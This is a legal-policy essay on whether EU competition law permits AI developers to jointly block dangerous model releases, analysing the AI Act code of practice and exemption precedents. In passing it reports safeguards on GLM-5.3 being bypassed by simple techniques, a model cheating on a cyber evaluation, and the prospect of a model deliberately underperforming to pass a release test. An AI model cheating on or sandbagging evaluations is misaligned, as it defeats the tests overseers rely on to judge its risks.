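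The consortium should also define its objective narrowly. A court can judge whether a veto was needed to keep novices from making biological weapons, but it could hardly judge whether one was needed to give society time to adapt, because nobody could say when society had adapted. That broader aim also involves trade-offs between jobs, growth and security that people normally expect parliaments to make. The Court did not adopt the Advocate General's proposal to reserve such choices for public authorities, so the broad aim is not ruled out, but the consortium would struggle to prove that any particular veto was necessary for it.

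### Does a veto help if outsiders can release similar models?

A veto binds only the members. If an outsider releases a similar model, the veto has only delayed the danger to the public. Outsiders include any leading lab that refuses to join and the developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, and which nobody can recall once the weights are public.

Recent estimates of how far open-weight models trail the leaders range from about two to seven months. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures each model's lag as the time between the release of its weights and the earlier date when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026, and 93 days behind on 3 December, when it was still the best open-weight model. Amazon's Ergo,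 the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites an average gap of about four months, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer gap for the skills used in cyberattacks.

These estimates suggest that a veto can cause a delay of months, not years. They may understate the delay, because they start from the day a closed model went on sale. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and outsiders may take longer to match a model they cannot study. But the delay could shrink to almost nothing if a leading lab stayed out of the consortium. None of the estimates measures how much models help with biological weapons, so a consortium that blocks models on that ground would need its own evidence.

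Restricting access to a model for a few months can be worthwhile if somebody uses the time. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattack tools on its own, and gave access only to trusted defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The paper, published about five months after the announcement, also reports that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, had similarly strong abilities. In the paper's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Barry also ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models on cyber skills.

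The comparison with biology is imperfect because a software company can repair a flaw in days and send the repair to every user, but nobody can develop and distribute a vaccine in five months against a disease that does not yet exist. For a biological risk, the delay would mainly be useful for repairing the model itself, for example by removing the dangerous knowledge or adding safeguards.

Outsiders may also hold back voluntarily. *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying a release of weights. That weakens the claim that outsiders will always undo the members' restraint. But if Anthropic's tests are right, the delay did not produce safeguards that withstand simple attacks.

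### How reliable are the tests?

A veto based on a bad test is unsuitable even if there is no one outside the consortium. The test can pass a dangerous model, which defeats the veto's purpose, or fail a harmless one, which restricts competition without improving safety.

AI model tests in general are open to doubt. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the research group Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks, the standard tests of what models can do. It verified one, judged three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four. The sample was small, and the reviews were not meant to assess tests used for release decisions. A model can also distort its own result. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, covers an evaluation of the Z.ai model's cyber skills by Irregular, a testing company. A model that cheats may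 look more capable than it is. A model that deliberately did badly would be a worse problem for the consortium, because it would look less capable than it is and pass the release test.

The exception does not require a perfect test. In *Meca-Medina*, the Court accepted a doping threshold that was based on the science of its time and left a margin above natural levels. A consortium could leave a similar margin by blocking a model only if it scores well above a novice who has a textbook and a search engine. It should also record known errors and have a second laboratory repeat the test. The consortium cannot count on the leniency that the Court showed the Dutch Bar, so it should expect to defend its test with evidence.

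### Would something milder work as well?

An opponent could propose three obvious alternatives: that each developer hold back on its own, that developers test one another's models without a veto, or that public authorities regulate releases.

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview without needing its rivals' agreement, so a single firm can restrict a release on its own. The usual reply is that such restraint does not last, because developers face a prisoner's dilemma. The Mythos case does not refute this, because by Anthropic's account it was the first model with that ability, so customers who wanted the same thing had nowhere else to go. A lab whose rivals are two weeks behind loses more by waiting, and its restraint protects the public for only two weeks. The consortium would need evidence that its members usually have rivals that close behind, such as board papers in which a lab cites a rival's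 launch as a reason to release.

Shared testing without a veto is a stronger alternative. Felstead explains that it can find dangers that a developer would miss on its own. If the developers also publish the results, customers can avoid models that fail. Whether this is enough depends on who would be harmed. If a model gives bad medical advice, the hospitals that might buy it have good reason to read the results, and a veto is probably unnecessary. If a model helps people make weapons, the victims are mostly not its customers, and the few customers who want a weapon would prefer a model that failed. Publishing the results is therefore less effective against such misuse than keeping the model off the market.

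Another option is limited release, in which the developer gives the model only to users it has checked, as Anthropic did. For most dangerous models, this keeps much of the benefit and removes much of the risk. A veto that forbids even limited release would need a special reason, such as a danger that someone will steal the model.

The last alternative is regulation, which raises the most basic objection to the consortium. If developers cannot restrain themselves because rivals would gain, then everyone needs the same binding rule, and legislatures exist to make such rules. Unlike a private agreement, a law would bind outsiders, and the legislators who passed it would answer to voters. This objection is largely convincing as a matter of policy.

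As a legal matter, an effective law already in force should defeat the consortium's claim that its restrictions are necessary, but the mere possibility of a better law should not. The necessity condition compares the restriction with other measures that would be as effective, and in *API* the Court relied on rules about drivers' hours and vehicles that were already in force. The Bar's ban in *Wouters* survived even though the Dutch state could have regulated partnerships itself.

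The AI Act already goes some way towards that. Besides imposing the duties in Article 55, it lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The consortium could answer that the Commission needs time to evaluate a model, and that a recall achieves nothing once people have downloaded the weights. This argument justifies a private block only until the Commission can act. The consortium would strengthen its case by reporting each failed test to the Commission at once and accepting the Commission's decision.

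### One model or every model

A veto can be necessary and still do too much harm to competition. If the consortium blocks one model for a fixed period of a few months, customers lose one product and the developer can still sell its other models. A standing veto over all releases of the most capable models would affect every important launch in the industry. Developers would plan their research around what the consortium was likely to approve, and investors would hesitate to fund anything else. Some models would never be built as a result, and a court could not easily measure that harm.

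Even a standing veto would not eliminate all competition, because outsiders would remain. On 3 December 2026, the best closed model scored 368 on the index Raschka uses, and the best open-weight model scored 337. But the consortium can rely on this argument only so far, because the closer the outsiders are in capability, the more competition survives and the less the veto achieves. If the consortium recruits them, the veto becomes more effective but customers have fewer alternatives. A veto over one narrow danger is easier to defend on both competition and effectiveness, since the members still compete on everything else.

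Under *ROGON*, the consortium may argue that a risk of mass death justifies a serious restriction. This is correct but incomplete, because a court should also ask how likely the harm is and how much the veto reduces the risk. Otherwise, a developer could justify any restriction by imagining a large enough catastrophe. The court should also count the benefits the public loses. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that the abilities that make GLM-5.3 useful to attackers can also help defenders.

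### A 90-day block

Suppose five leading developers form an association and publish a rule that no member may release a model that gives people without training in biology substantial help in making a known pathogen. An independent laboratory tests each model by comparing how far volunteers get in planning the work with the model and with a search engine alone. The rule states how large a difference counts as a failure. On 1 March, one member's new model fails the test.

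The member may not release the model until 30 May, 90 days later, unless a repaired version passes sooner. In the meantime, it may sell its other models and give the blocked one to vetted researchers. The other members do not see the test results and have no say in the decision. If the member objects, a panel of experts with no stake in any developer must review the block within ten days, and the member can also go to a national court in the EU. This member thinks the laboratory is wrong. It loses before the panel and sues.

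The objective is legitimate and specific. Competitors did not make the decision, so the member has little basis for claiming that they used safety as a pretext.

The suitability of a block depends partly on how soon outsiders catch up. If the member had released the model on 1 March and an open-weight developer had trailed it by 64 days, as Kimi did, the outsider would have caught up on 4 May. The last 26 days of the block would then have protected almost nobody. If the lag had been six months, the outsider would have caught up only after the block ended. The consortium can deal with this uncertainty by ending a block early if a model with the same dangerous ability becomes freely available.

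The member will also argue that a model too dangerous to release on 29 May will still be too dangerous two days later. The consortium has to explain what the 90 days are for, much as the Commission broke down the four years of the non-compete clause in *Remia*. It might allow 45 days to repair the model, 15 to test it again and 30 for the Commission to decide whether to intervene, but 90 days is too long if repairs usually take a week.

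The dispute itself helps the consortium show necessity. The member wants to release the model, so leaving this firm to restrain itself has failed. Publishing the test result would not have stopped people who want a weapon, and the rule already allows limited release. The court would therefore concentrate on whether the laboratory's result was sound. The consortium should have little difficulty showing proportionality, because the block affects one product for three months and every member can still launch models that pass.

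Review by the panel is not enough. White & Case explain that in the case about the former Juventus directors, the Court required effective judicial review of professional bans. The reviewing court must be able to examine all the relevant facts and law, suspend the ban while it considers the case, and annul it. A body within the sport can do this only if it is independent and legislation, not just the association's statutes, provides for its existence and composition. The judgment concerned Italian sports legislation, but a panel created by contract would not meet the same standard. For a 90-day block, the power to suspend matters most, because the block would end long before a full trial did.

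On these facts, the consortium would have a good chance of meeting the conditions, provided the laboratory could show that its test predicts real help to novices, but few real agreements would be designed this carefully.

### Changing one feature at a time

A consortium might block a model because its experts consider it too dangerous, without having published criteria for that judgement. A court might well then reconsider whether the block restricts competition by object, since FIFA and UEFA's approval rules were found to do so for lack of criteria. If the court still reached the Wouters exception, the block would fail the necessity test, because a published threshold would protect the public equally well and leave less room for abuse. Without a threshold, the court also couldn't tell whether the consortium had blocked more than it needed to.

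In this variant, the threshold stays the same, but the other four members vote on whether the model has exceeded it. The restriction again fails the necessity test, because an independent laboratory can read the same results at least as well and gains nothing from a delay. The vote would also cast doubt on the objective if, for example, members tended to block models that competed with their own next launch. Members could still contribute their expertise by giving the laboratory written comments on the method before any model is tested.

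**A restriction that exempts models already on the market would fail the suitability test.** If a model on sale since January gives novices the same help as a new one, blocking the new one in March does not keep that help from them. The exemption would also favour incumbents, as FIFA's rule on approaching players did, and could lead a court back to a finding of restriction by object. The consortium could avoid the problem by testing existing models too and withdrawing those that fail. It could not withdraw open weights that people had already downloaded, but if those give the same help, there is little reason to block the new model.

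The block has no time limit and lasts until the consortium decides to lift it. A block that expires unless the model fails a fresh test would protect the public just as well, so an open-ended one goes further than necessary. It would also become less suitable every month as outsiders caught up. Its proportionality would be doubtful too, because the developer could lose the whole commercial life of a model that competitors overtake within the year. A consortium that expects some dangers to last longer than 90 days can provide for renewal, but it should have to prove its case again for each renewal.

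## Whether an EU code of practice changes the answer

An association that blocks a model for 90 days on its own authority has to defend every choice behind the block, from the risk it picked to the laboratory it hired. Its position would be stronger if a public authority had made some of those choices. Most leading developers have signed a voluntary EU code of practice, which they can use to show that they comply with the AI Act, and an association might argue that its block merely carries out that code. The code would help it prove that its aim is genuine. But the code leaves each developer to decide alone whether to release a model, so it does little to protect developers who decide together.

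### Who wrote the code and what it does in law

The AI Act, as reproduced in INNOQ's *Article 56*, requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice for the whole EU. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The code for those models was published on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), 13 independent experts developed it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including the companies that make the models. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models, those the Act treats as posing systemic risk.

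*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published by the European Commission, lists 21 signatories to the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Neither Meta nor any leading Chinese developer is on the list, so even a veto that covered every signatory would miss the makers of the best open-weight models.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, signatories may rely on the code to show that they meet their duties under Articles 53 and 55 of the Act, except for any chapter they opt out of. The Commission concentrates on checking whether signatories keep to the code, while other companies have to show compliance in some other way. However, the safety chapter itself, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), states that following the code is not conclusive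 evidence of compliance. A signatory can therefore follow the code fully and still infringe the AI Act, and following it is even less of a guarantee of compliance with competition law.

The Act's original Article 56(6), reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, allowed the Commission to approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity within the Union". The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the Member States, confirmed only that the code was adequate. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, then removed the power. According to Recital 41, it did so because such codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption that a company complies with the Act. The argument that the code has the force of law is therefore weaker now than in 2025.

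### A veto that each developer holds alone

The safety chapter already contains something like a release veto. Under Measure 4.1, each signatory defines measurable risk levels for its models, mostly by what a model can do, and explains which it considers acceptable. It must leave a safety margin, for example in case its tests have missed some of a model's abilities. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may go on developing, selling or using a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must keep the model off the market, restrict access or withdraw it, as necessary, then add safeguards and assess the model again.

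Unlike members of a consortium, each signatory to the code decides for itself how much risk is too much. One developer might withhold any model that raises a novice's success rate in planning a biological attack by at least 20%, while another sets the threshold at 30%, and both may comply with the code if each can justify its choice. Signatories send the AI Office a report with their reasons by the time the model goes on sale, but the code does not make them wait for the Office's approval. If the Office believes they are acting in good faith, the full report may follow up to 15 working days later, but they must send an interim report with their reasons without delay.

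Enforcement has only just begun. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties behind the code took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could demand information or order recalls only from 2 August 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was still gathering information and had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been and what the companies had changed since. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the more basic question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment at all.

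Uuk also describes an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament ask for full enforcement, including fines and removal from the market. They point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about their own models, and they want the EU to be able to check those declarations. A consortium could use this complaint to argue that the rules do not yet protect the public well enough, but it would then be harder to argue that the rules forced the developers to act together.

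### Three ways to use the code

Whether Article 101 applies depends on what the signatories do with the code. If a signatory simply keeps its own promise to the regulator, it decides alone which risks to accept and acts as independently as any firm that obeys a safety law.

This use of the code should be safe, even though more than 20 competitors have signed the same text and know that the others have signed it too. In *Eturas*, travel agencies that knew of a message setting a common limit on discounts could count as having coordinated. The code, however, sets no common threshold. A signatory knows that its rivals have promised to withhold models with unacceptable risks, but not which models they will consider unacceptable. Each company also gave its promise to a regulator, for a purpose that the Act already requires it to pursue.

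Signatories may instead agree among themselves how to apply the code. If five of them agree to treat the 20% figure as the limit, they replace five independent judgements with one, and Article 101 applies. Their agreement is in substance the binding promise of design 3, which has some chance of avoiding a finding of restriction by object if the test is precise and independent evaluators apply it. If they agree only to use the same testing method, and each company still chooses its own limit, the agreement is much closer to an optional standard.

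The code encourages some contact between competitors. Samwald and colleagues recommend sharing methods and infrastructure for testing models, which is fairly harmless. Their provision on forecasts is riskier. Each signatory has to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk its models have reached so far, and it may use aggregate forecasts produced with other developers. A developer can sometimes infer a rival's plans from such a forecast. If two developers average their estimates and get eight months, the one that estimated five knows that the other estimated 11. With three developers, the same firm could work out only that the other two estimated nine and a half months on average. An independent body should therefore collect the estimates from a larger group and publish only a broad range. Otherwise the developers risk the kind of exchange that the Court condemned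 in the Portuguese banks case.

The code also pushes signatories towards common practice by defining "best practice" as what developers of these models accept as the best way to assess and mitigate risks. A signatory therefore has a reason to find out what its rivals accept. It can often do so without meeting them, because signatories publish summaries of their safety frameworks where publication helps to control the risks.

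The signatories also meet in a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, which aims for coherent application of the code. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that on 17 July 2026 the members and the AI Office discussed how to carry out particular safety measures. The companies are not coordinating if the AI Office explains what a measure means and each of them then applies that explanation, but they are if they use the meeting to agree on a common threshold, even with a regulator present.

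None of the safety chapter's ten commitments mentions competition law. The closest provision is a recital under which signatories may make agreements to share information about risks, provided they comply with EU law. The Taskforce has rules of procedure, but the European Commission mentions no antitrust safeguards in its description of the group. Written agendas, minutes and a competition lawyer at meetings would help. A general reminder to obey competition law would add little, because it could not make a discussion of release dates lawful.

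Finally, signatories might agree to do more than the code requires. The 90-day block is an example, because the code allows a developer to release a model as soon as it finds the risks acceptable, even if a laboratory chosen by its competitors disagrees. A joint pause goes further, since it holds back models whose risks every member accepts. Such agreements plainly fall within Article 101, and developers have four arguments for invoking the code in their defence.

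### A recognised public objective

The developers could say they are protecting the public from dangers the code identifies. Samwald and colleagues list four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They also accept the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess. This is good evidence that the developers did not invent the objective as a pretext.

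A consortium would probably meet that condition even without the code. The code helps less at the object stage, where safety is still a neutral aim under *Tondela*, whoever has endorsed it. The Court found that the Irish beef processors' agreement to cut capacity had an anticompetitive object even though their government supported the cuts.

A better version of the argument treats the code as part of the agreement's legal context. Every signatory has already promised not to release a model whose risks are unacceptable, so the developers might say that an agreement to withhold such models removes nothing that anyone was free to sell. That would be true if they all judged every model in the same way, but the code lets them differ. When a member finds its own model acceptable but the common threshold forbids its release, the agreement removes a product that the code would have allowed. Even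 if the product were unlawful, the Slovak banks' case suggests that competitors should complain to the authorities rather than exclude it themselves.

The code may even weaken the consortium's case on necessity. An opponent can present Measure 4.2 as the less restrictive alternative, because it already obliges every signatory to withhold dangerous models without any agreement between competitors. The consortium would need evidence that the measure does not work, for instance that developers keep setting their limits just above their newest model's scores.

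### Public authority from the Union

A body that exercises public power falls outside Article 101 altogether, but for rule-making powers the Court of Justice of the European Union has required an express grant from a Member State, and the code comes from the Union. The wording of *ROGON* leaves a little room for powers granted by the Union. The Court mentioned Member States when it described bodies with a conferred power to make rules, but not when it referred to powers typical of a public authority. It would also be odd if a national parliament could give an association public authority but the EU legislature could not. The Court probably mentioned Member States because the earlier cases concerned national bodies.

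Even so, the argument fails, because the code gives no signatory any power over another. Signatories accept duties towards the AI Office, and the Taskforce helps them carry these out. To delegate such power, the EU would have to pass legislation that named the body, set the criteria for blocking a model and kept the final decision with a public authority.

EU law also limits what the EU may delegate. *Meroni* (1958) concerned private-law bodies that ran a scrap-metal scheme for the European steel industry. The Court held that a European institution may give such bodies clearly defined executive tasks, but not a wide discretion to make policy. The EU could perhaps let a private laboratory run a test with a fixed pass mark, but it would have far more trouble letting a group of developers judge whether a model's risks are acceptable to society.

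### Could the code have compelled the agreement?

Firms have a complete defence if the law left them no choice. The leading case is *Commission and France v Ladbroke Racing* (1997), in which a British bookmaker complained about the French system of horse-race betting. French law reserved certain bets placed away from the racecourse to a joint body of the racing companies. The Court held that Articles 101 and 102 cover only what firms do on their own initiative, so the articles do not apply if national legislation requires the anticompetitive conduct or creates a legal framework that leaves no possibility of competition. The articles still apply if the law left firms room to compete and they chose not to.

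The defence protects firms from punishment by a competition authority for past conduct that national law required, but not for conduct that the law merely encouraged or made easier. The Court held this in *Consorzio Industrie Fiammiferi* (2003), which concerned a consortium of Italian match makers set up by statute.

*Ladbroke* refers to national legislation, but its reasoning also fits EU legislation, since a firm has no more choice about obeying an EU regulation than a French statute. The developers would struggle to rely on it, however, because nothing in EU law requires them to agree with one another. The AI Act requires each of them to assess and mitigate the risks of its own models. The code is voluntary, and a company that refuses to sign it can show compliance by other means. If the Commission ordered five developers to withdraw their models, each could rely on the order to defend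 its own withdrawal, but they would not need an agreement.

The developers' best reply is that regulators can compel companies without legislating. The Commission questions companies, decides how closely to supervise them and can ultimately fine them, so a strong hint from it is hard to ignore. EU courts have accepted in principle that informal pressure can amount to compulsion. In *Asia Motor France* (1996), a dispute about limits on imports of Japanese cars into France, the Court of First Instance required objective evidence that the authorities had imposed the conduct through irresistible pressure, such as a threat of measures that would cause the firms substantial losses. The code falls far short of that standard, since Meta has not signed it and xAI has signed only one of its three chapters. A Commission official who told developers to agree on a pause or face a recall of all their models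 would come much closer to meeting it.

### What the Commission's approval is worth

The last argument is that the Commission has approved the code and so cannot punish companies for following it. This argument is stronger than one based on an ordinary regulator's approval, because the Commission is also the EU's main competition enforcer. A company that did only what the code requires could reasonably feel misled if the Commission treated that as a cartel.

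But under the amended Article 56(6) of the AI Act, the Commission assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55. It can find that a code does so without considering what the signatories might agree among themselves. In *Schenker* (2013), Austrian freight forwarders had relied on a lawyer's advice and on an Austrian court's decision that their arrangement was a minor cartel that national law allowed. The Court held that neither protected them from a fine under EU law. Companies can claim a legitimate expectation only if the competent authority has given them precise assurances. The Commission could give such assurances about a particular agreement, but it does not do so by finding the code adequate.

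A regulator's approval of the conduct itself may not be enough either. In *Deutsche Telekom* (2010), a German regulator had approved the company's charges, but the Court still upheld a fine for abuse of dominance because the company could have avoided squeezing its competitors by applying to change its retail charges. By the same reasoning, developers who agreed on a threshold at a meeting chaired by the AI Office could not use the Office's role as a defence if the code had left each of them free to choose its own.

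Official encouragement can still reduce a fine, because the Commission's 2006 guidelines on fines list authorisation or encouragement by public authorities as a mitigating circumstance. Minutes showing that the AI Office urged signatories to adopt a common threshold would therefore be valuable evidence. They would be little help against customers who sued for damages, because damages compensate customers for the harm they suffered, regardless of how blameworthy the developers were. The minutes also would not make a void agreement enforceable.

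### When public authorities encourage cartels

EU law also restrains the authorities. In *Van Eycke* (1988), a case about Belgian rules on savings accounts, the Court explained that a Member State breaks EU law if it requires or favours agreements that infringe what is now Article 101, or reinforces their effects. The same applies if it deprives its own legislation of its official character by handing private traders responsibility for economic decisions. For example, if bakers agree on the price of bread, a minister may not make that price compulsory for every bakery. The Court repeated part of this rule in *ROGON*, for professional bodies with delegated powers.

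The duty rests on the Member States' obligation to cooperate sincerely with the Union, so it does not apply directly to the Commission. But other parts of the Treaties limit the Commission in a similar way. Article 105 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union makes it responsible for ensuring that the principles of Articles 101 and 102 apply. It may act only within its powers, which do not include a general power to authorise what Article 101 prohibits. A Commission official who encouraged developers to make an unlawful pact would be working against the Commission's task.

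The two limits differ in how a court can enforce them. A national court can set aside a national law that reinforces a cartel, but only the EU courts can annul an EU measure or declare it invalid, and only if the measure has legal effects. An invitation to a meeting has none, so the developers would carry most of the risk. This matters when the President of the Commission offers to bring AI labs together to discuss slowing down, or when the code refers to the AI Office fostering collaboration between developers. The Commission can safely hear the developers' views and then decide for itself what each must do. If it asks them to settle the matter among themselves, they may reach an agreement that it later has to prosecute or that a national court declares void.

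The AI Act offers a safer way to reach a common threshold. Under Article 56(9), the Commission may adopt common rules for carrying out Articles 53 and 55 if a code proves inadequate, and the 2026 amendment kept this power. Such rules would also bind Meta and any Chinese developer that places its models on the EU market. Because the law would require developers to follow them, developers would have no agreement of their own to defend. But the Commission would first have to reverse its finding that the present code is adequate. Developers who wanted a stricter common threshold before then would still have to agree on it themselves and justify that agreement under Article 101.

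## The Article 101(3) exemption as the remaining route

If a court finds that an AI release consortium restricts competition by object, the consortium can be lawful only under the Article 101(3) exemption. In principle any agreement can qualify, even price-fixing. But the exemption requires weighing an agreement's benefits to customers against its harms to them, and a pact to withhold dangerous models would protect people mainly as potential victims, whether or not they ever use AI. The developers' chances depend largely on how far that protection counts as a benefit to customers.

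### The four conditions and the evidence for them

In *Superleague*, the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what a party claiming the exemption must show.

1. The agreement brings efficiency gains, by improving the production or distribution of goods or services or by promoting technical or economic progress.
2. Users receive a fair share of the benefit.
3. Every restriction in the agreement is indispensable to the gains.
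4. The agreement does not let the parties eliminate all effective competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

A party that fails any one condition cannot get the exemption. The gains must be objective advantages, not just higher profits for the parties, and they must make up for the harm to competition. If ferry companies coordinate their timetables, for example, passengers' shorter waits count as a gain, but the companies' higher margins do not.

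When a restriction by object affects several groups of users, the court has to check whether each group benefits. FIFA and UEFA would have to show that their approval rules benefited clubs, professional and amateur players, young players and spectators. To decide whether the restriction is indispensable, the court compares the agreement with realistic alternatives that restrict competition less. Under the last condition, a large combined market share is a warning sign, but the court also considers whether other ways of competing remain open.

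A party relying on the exemption needs "convincing arguments and evidence" on each point and must establish the efficiency gains with a sufficient degree of probability. If its evidence requires a response and the other side gives none, the court may treat the burden of proof as met. FIFA and UEFA's aims, "however laudable", did not release them from showing "genuine, quantifiable efficiency gains".

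*Royal Antwerp* sets the same standard. Real incentives to train young players may be enough to defend the home-grown player rules under free-movement law. Under Article 101(3), however, the football associations would have to show how large the gains are and that they outweigh the lost competition for talent.

### Does protecting the public benefit the consumer?

Normally, the people harmed by a restriction must also benefit from it. In *MasterCard*, the Court accepted that a court may consider advantages in a connected market, but it held that shops had to benefit too, because gains for cardholders could not by themselves make up for the fees that shops paid.

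The European Commission applied this principle to the public interest in its 2023 Horizontal Guidelines, which cover cooperation between competitors. In the chapter on sustainability, the Commission recognises that buyers can benefit from using a greener product, as when organic vegetables taste better. Buyers may also value what the product does for others, which companies can measure by how much more people will pay for, for example, furniture made from sustainably grown wood. Finally, buyers may share in a "collective benefit" to a wider section of society, whether or not those buyers care about it.

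The Commission counts collective benefits only to the extent that they reach consumers in the market concerned, who must be part of the group that benefits or substantially overlap with it. For example, drivers who have to buy cleaner, more expensive fuel also breathe the cleaner air. By contrast, Europeans who buy shirts made of sustainable cotton do not use the water that the cotton farmers save, so that benefit counts only to the extent that they would pay for it.

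Many people had hoped that benefits outside the market would count for more. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *The new sustainability chapter in the Horizontal Guidelines* (2023) reports that they still play a very minor role for the Commission, and contrasts this with Austria's more generous approach. A more generous national law would not help AI developers, however, because a Member State cannot permit an agreement that Article 101 prohibits. A PYMNTS column (2023) complains that the weight of collective benefits is unclear and the burden of proof heavy. Supporters of a wider view can also point to the Treaty, which requires a high level of health protection in all EU policies, presumably including competition policy.

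The argument for the narrow view is that companies should not be able to make their customers pay for a public benefit the companies have chosen. This is persuasive for ordinary products, but less so when the alternative is a large number of deaths. Even then, the customers have not agreed to pay, and a parliament could require them to by law.

The narrow view may not exclude much for AI. An engineered epidemic would threaten users of AI models as well as non-users, so the users resemble the drivers more than the shirt buyers. The developers could count only the protection of their European users. If those users made up a third of the people protected, the developers could claim roughly a third of the benefit. They would have more trouble with a danger that mostly threatened people elsewhere, such as an attack on the power grid of a country where they have few customers.

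The guidelines do not list AI safety as a sustainability objective, but the list is open and already includes human rights and resilient infrastructure. The omission should not matter much, since their sustainability chapter interprets the same four Article 101(3) conditions that apply to every agreement.

In the chapter, the Commission warns that an agreement cannot escape the prohibition simply by referring to sustainability, and cites *Wouters* in a footnote. The Commission adopted the guidelines about six months before the December 2023 rulings, so the footnote does not limit the exception to restrictions by effect. The Commission also suggests that a well-documented sustainability objective can cast doubt on whether an agreement restricts competition by object. That suggestion is hard to reconcile with what the Court later said in *Tondela* about aims that are neutral for competition.

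### Washing machines: an agreement that passed

The European Commission's *Decisión de la Comisión de 24 de enero de 1999* (2000), known as *CECED* after the appliance makers' association, is the best precedent for a joint withdrawal of products. (The Official Journal dates the decision to January 1999, but it cites a regulation from June of that year, and EESC (2004) gives the date as 24 January 2000.) The EU graded washing machines from A to G for energy efficiency. In 1997, manufacturers with about 90% of the European market agreed to stop making and importing machines in the lowest grades, E to G, by the end of that year and most D machines two years later. Others joined, raising the share to 95%.

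The Commission found that the agreement had the object of restricting competition. It would remove 1,718 of the 2,730 models on the market in 1995, although the grades being removed made up only 10% to 11% of the machines sold in 1997. Some manufacturers already concentrated on efficient machines, and under the agreement they could be sure that nobody would undercut them with cheap, wasteful ones. Upgrading a machine from the lower grades to grade C would cost between €6.30 and €60, or 1.2% to 11.5% of the average selling price.

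The Commission nevertheless granted an exemption until the end of 2001. Buyers would recover the extra cost through lower electricity bills within 9 to 40 months, and a machine lasted 12 years on average. The Commission also valued the avoided pollution, using €41 to €61 per tonne of carbon dioxide, and estimated that the benefits to society were more than seven times the extra purchase cost. It added that these benefits would have given users a fair share even if individual buyers had saved nothing.

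It considered three milder measures and found that none would work as well. An industry-wide average target alone would have let powerful retailers keep ordering the cheap machines. Information campaigns would not have been enough, because buyers ignore the pollution they cause for others. The EU's ecolabel rewarded the best machines but did nothing about the worst. The manufacturers also still competed on price, brand and technical features.

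According to European Sources Online, the Commission later closed its examination of similar agreements on dishwashers and water heaters after concluding that the energy savings and environmental benefits outweighed the restrictions.

Developers should be careful about relying on the remark about benefits to society, which seems to let a benefit to the public replace a benefit to the buyer. In the guidelines' modern version of the case, manufacturers phase out models that account for 35% of sales, and prices for the buyers affected rise by at least €40 to €70. The agreement still qualifies, but mainly because the average buyer recovers the extra cost within one to two years. The Commission counts only the share of the environmental benefit that reaches the buyers, and only where other rules have not already dealt with the pollution.

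### Coal plants: an agreement that failed

In 2013, Dutch electricity producers planned to close five 1980s coal-fired power plants early, as part of a national energy agreement among employers, unions, environmental groups and public authorities. Their trade association asked the Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM) for its view of the plan. ACM's *Analyse van de Autoriteit Consument en Markt* is informal and not binding, but it shows in detail how an authority can weigh a public benefit.

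The plants had about 10% of Dutch generating capacity. Closing them would raise the wholesale price of electricity by an estimated 0.9%, which would cost users €75 million a year from 2016 to 2021. After that the closures would make no difference, because the plants would have shut anyway. To estimate the benefits, ACM multiplied the expected reduction in each pollutant by a value per kilogram.

| Pollutant | Reduction per year | Value per kilogram | Value per year |
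|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxides | 1.5 million kg | €9.40 | €14.1 million |
| Sulphur dioxide | 2.0 million kg | €5.40 | €10.8 million |
| Fine particles | 0.1 million kg | €44.30 | €4.4 million |

The total was about €30 million a year, less than half the cost. ACM therefore did not need to examine the other conditions.

The plants would also have emitted 4.7 million tonnes less carbon dioxide a year, but ACM gave this almost no weight. Under the EU's emissions trading system, the producers' unused allowances would have gone to other companies, which could then have emitted more. This decided the outcome, because at the values the Commission had used in *CECED*, the reduction would have been worth €193 million to €287 million a year, several times the cost to users. ACM was probably right to leave it out, because a reduction offset by emissions elsewhere is not a benefit. A consortium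 that blocks a model has the same problem if an outsider soon releases an equivalent.

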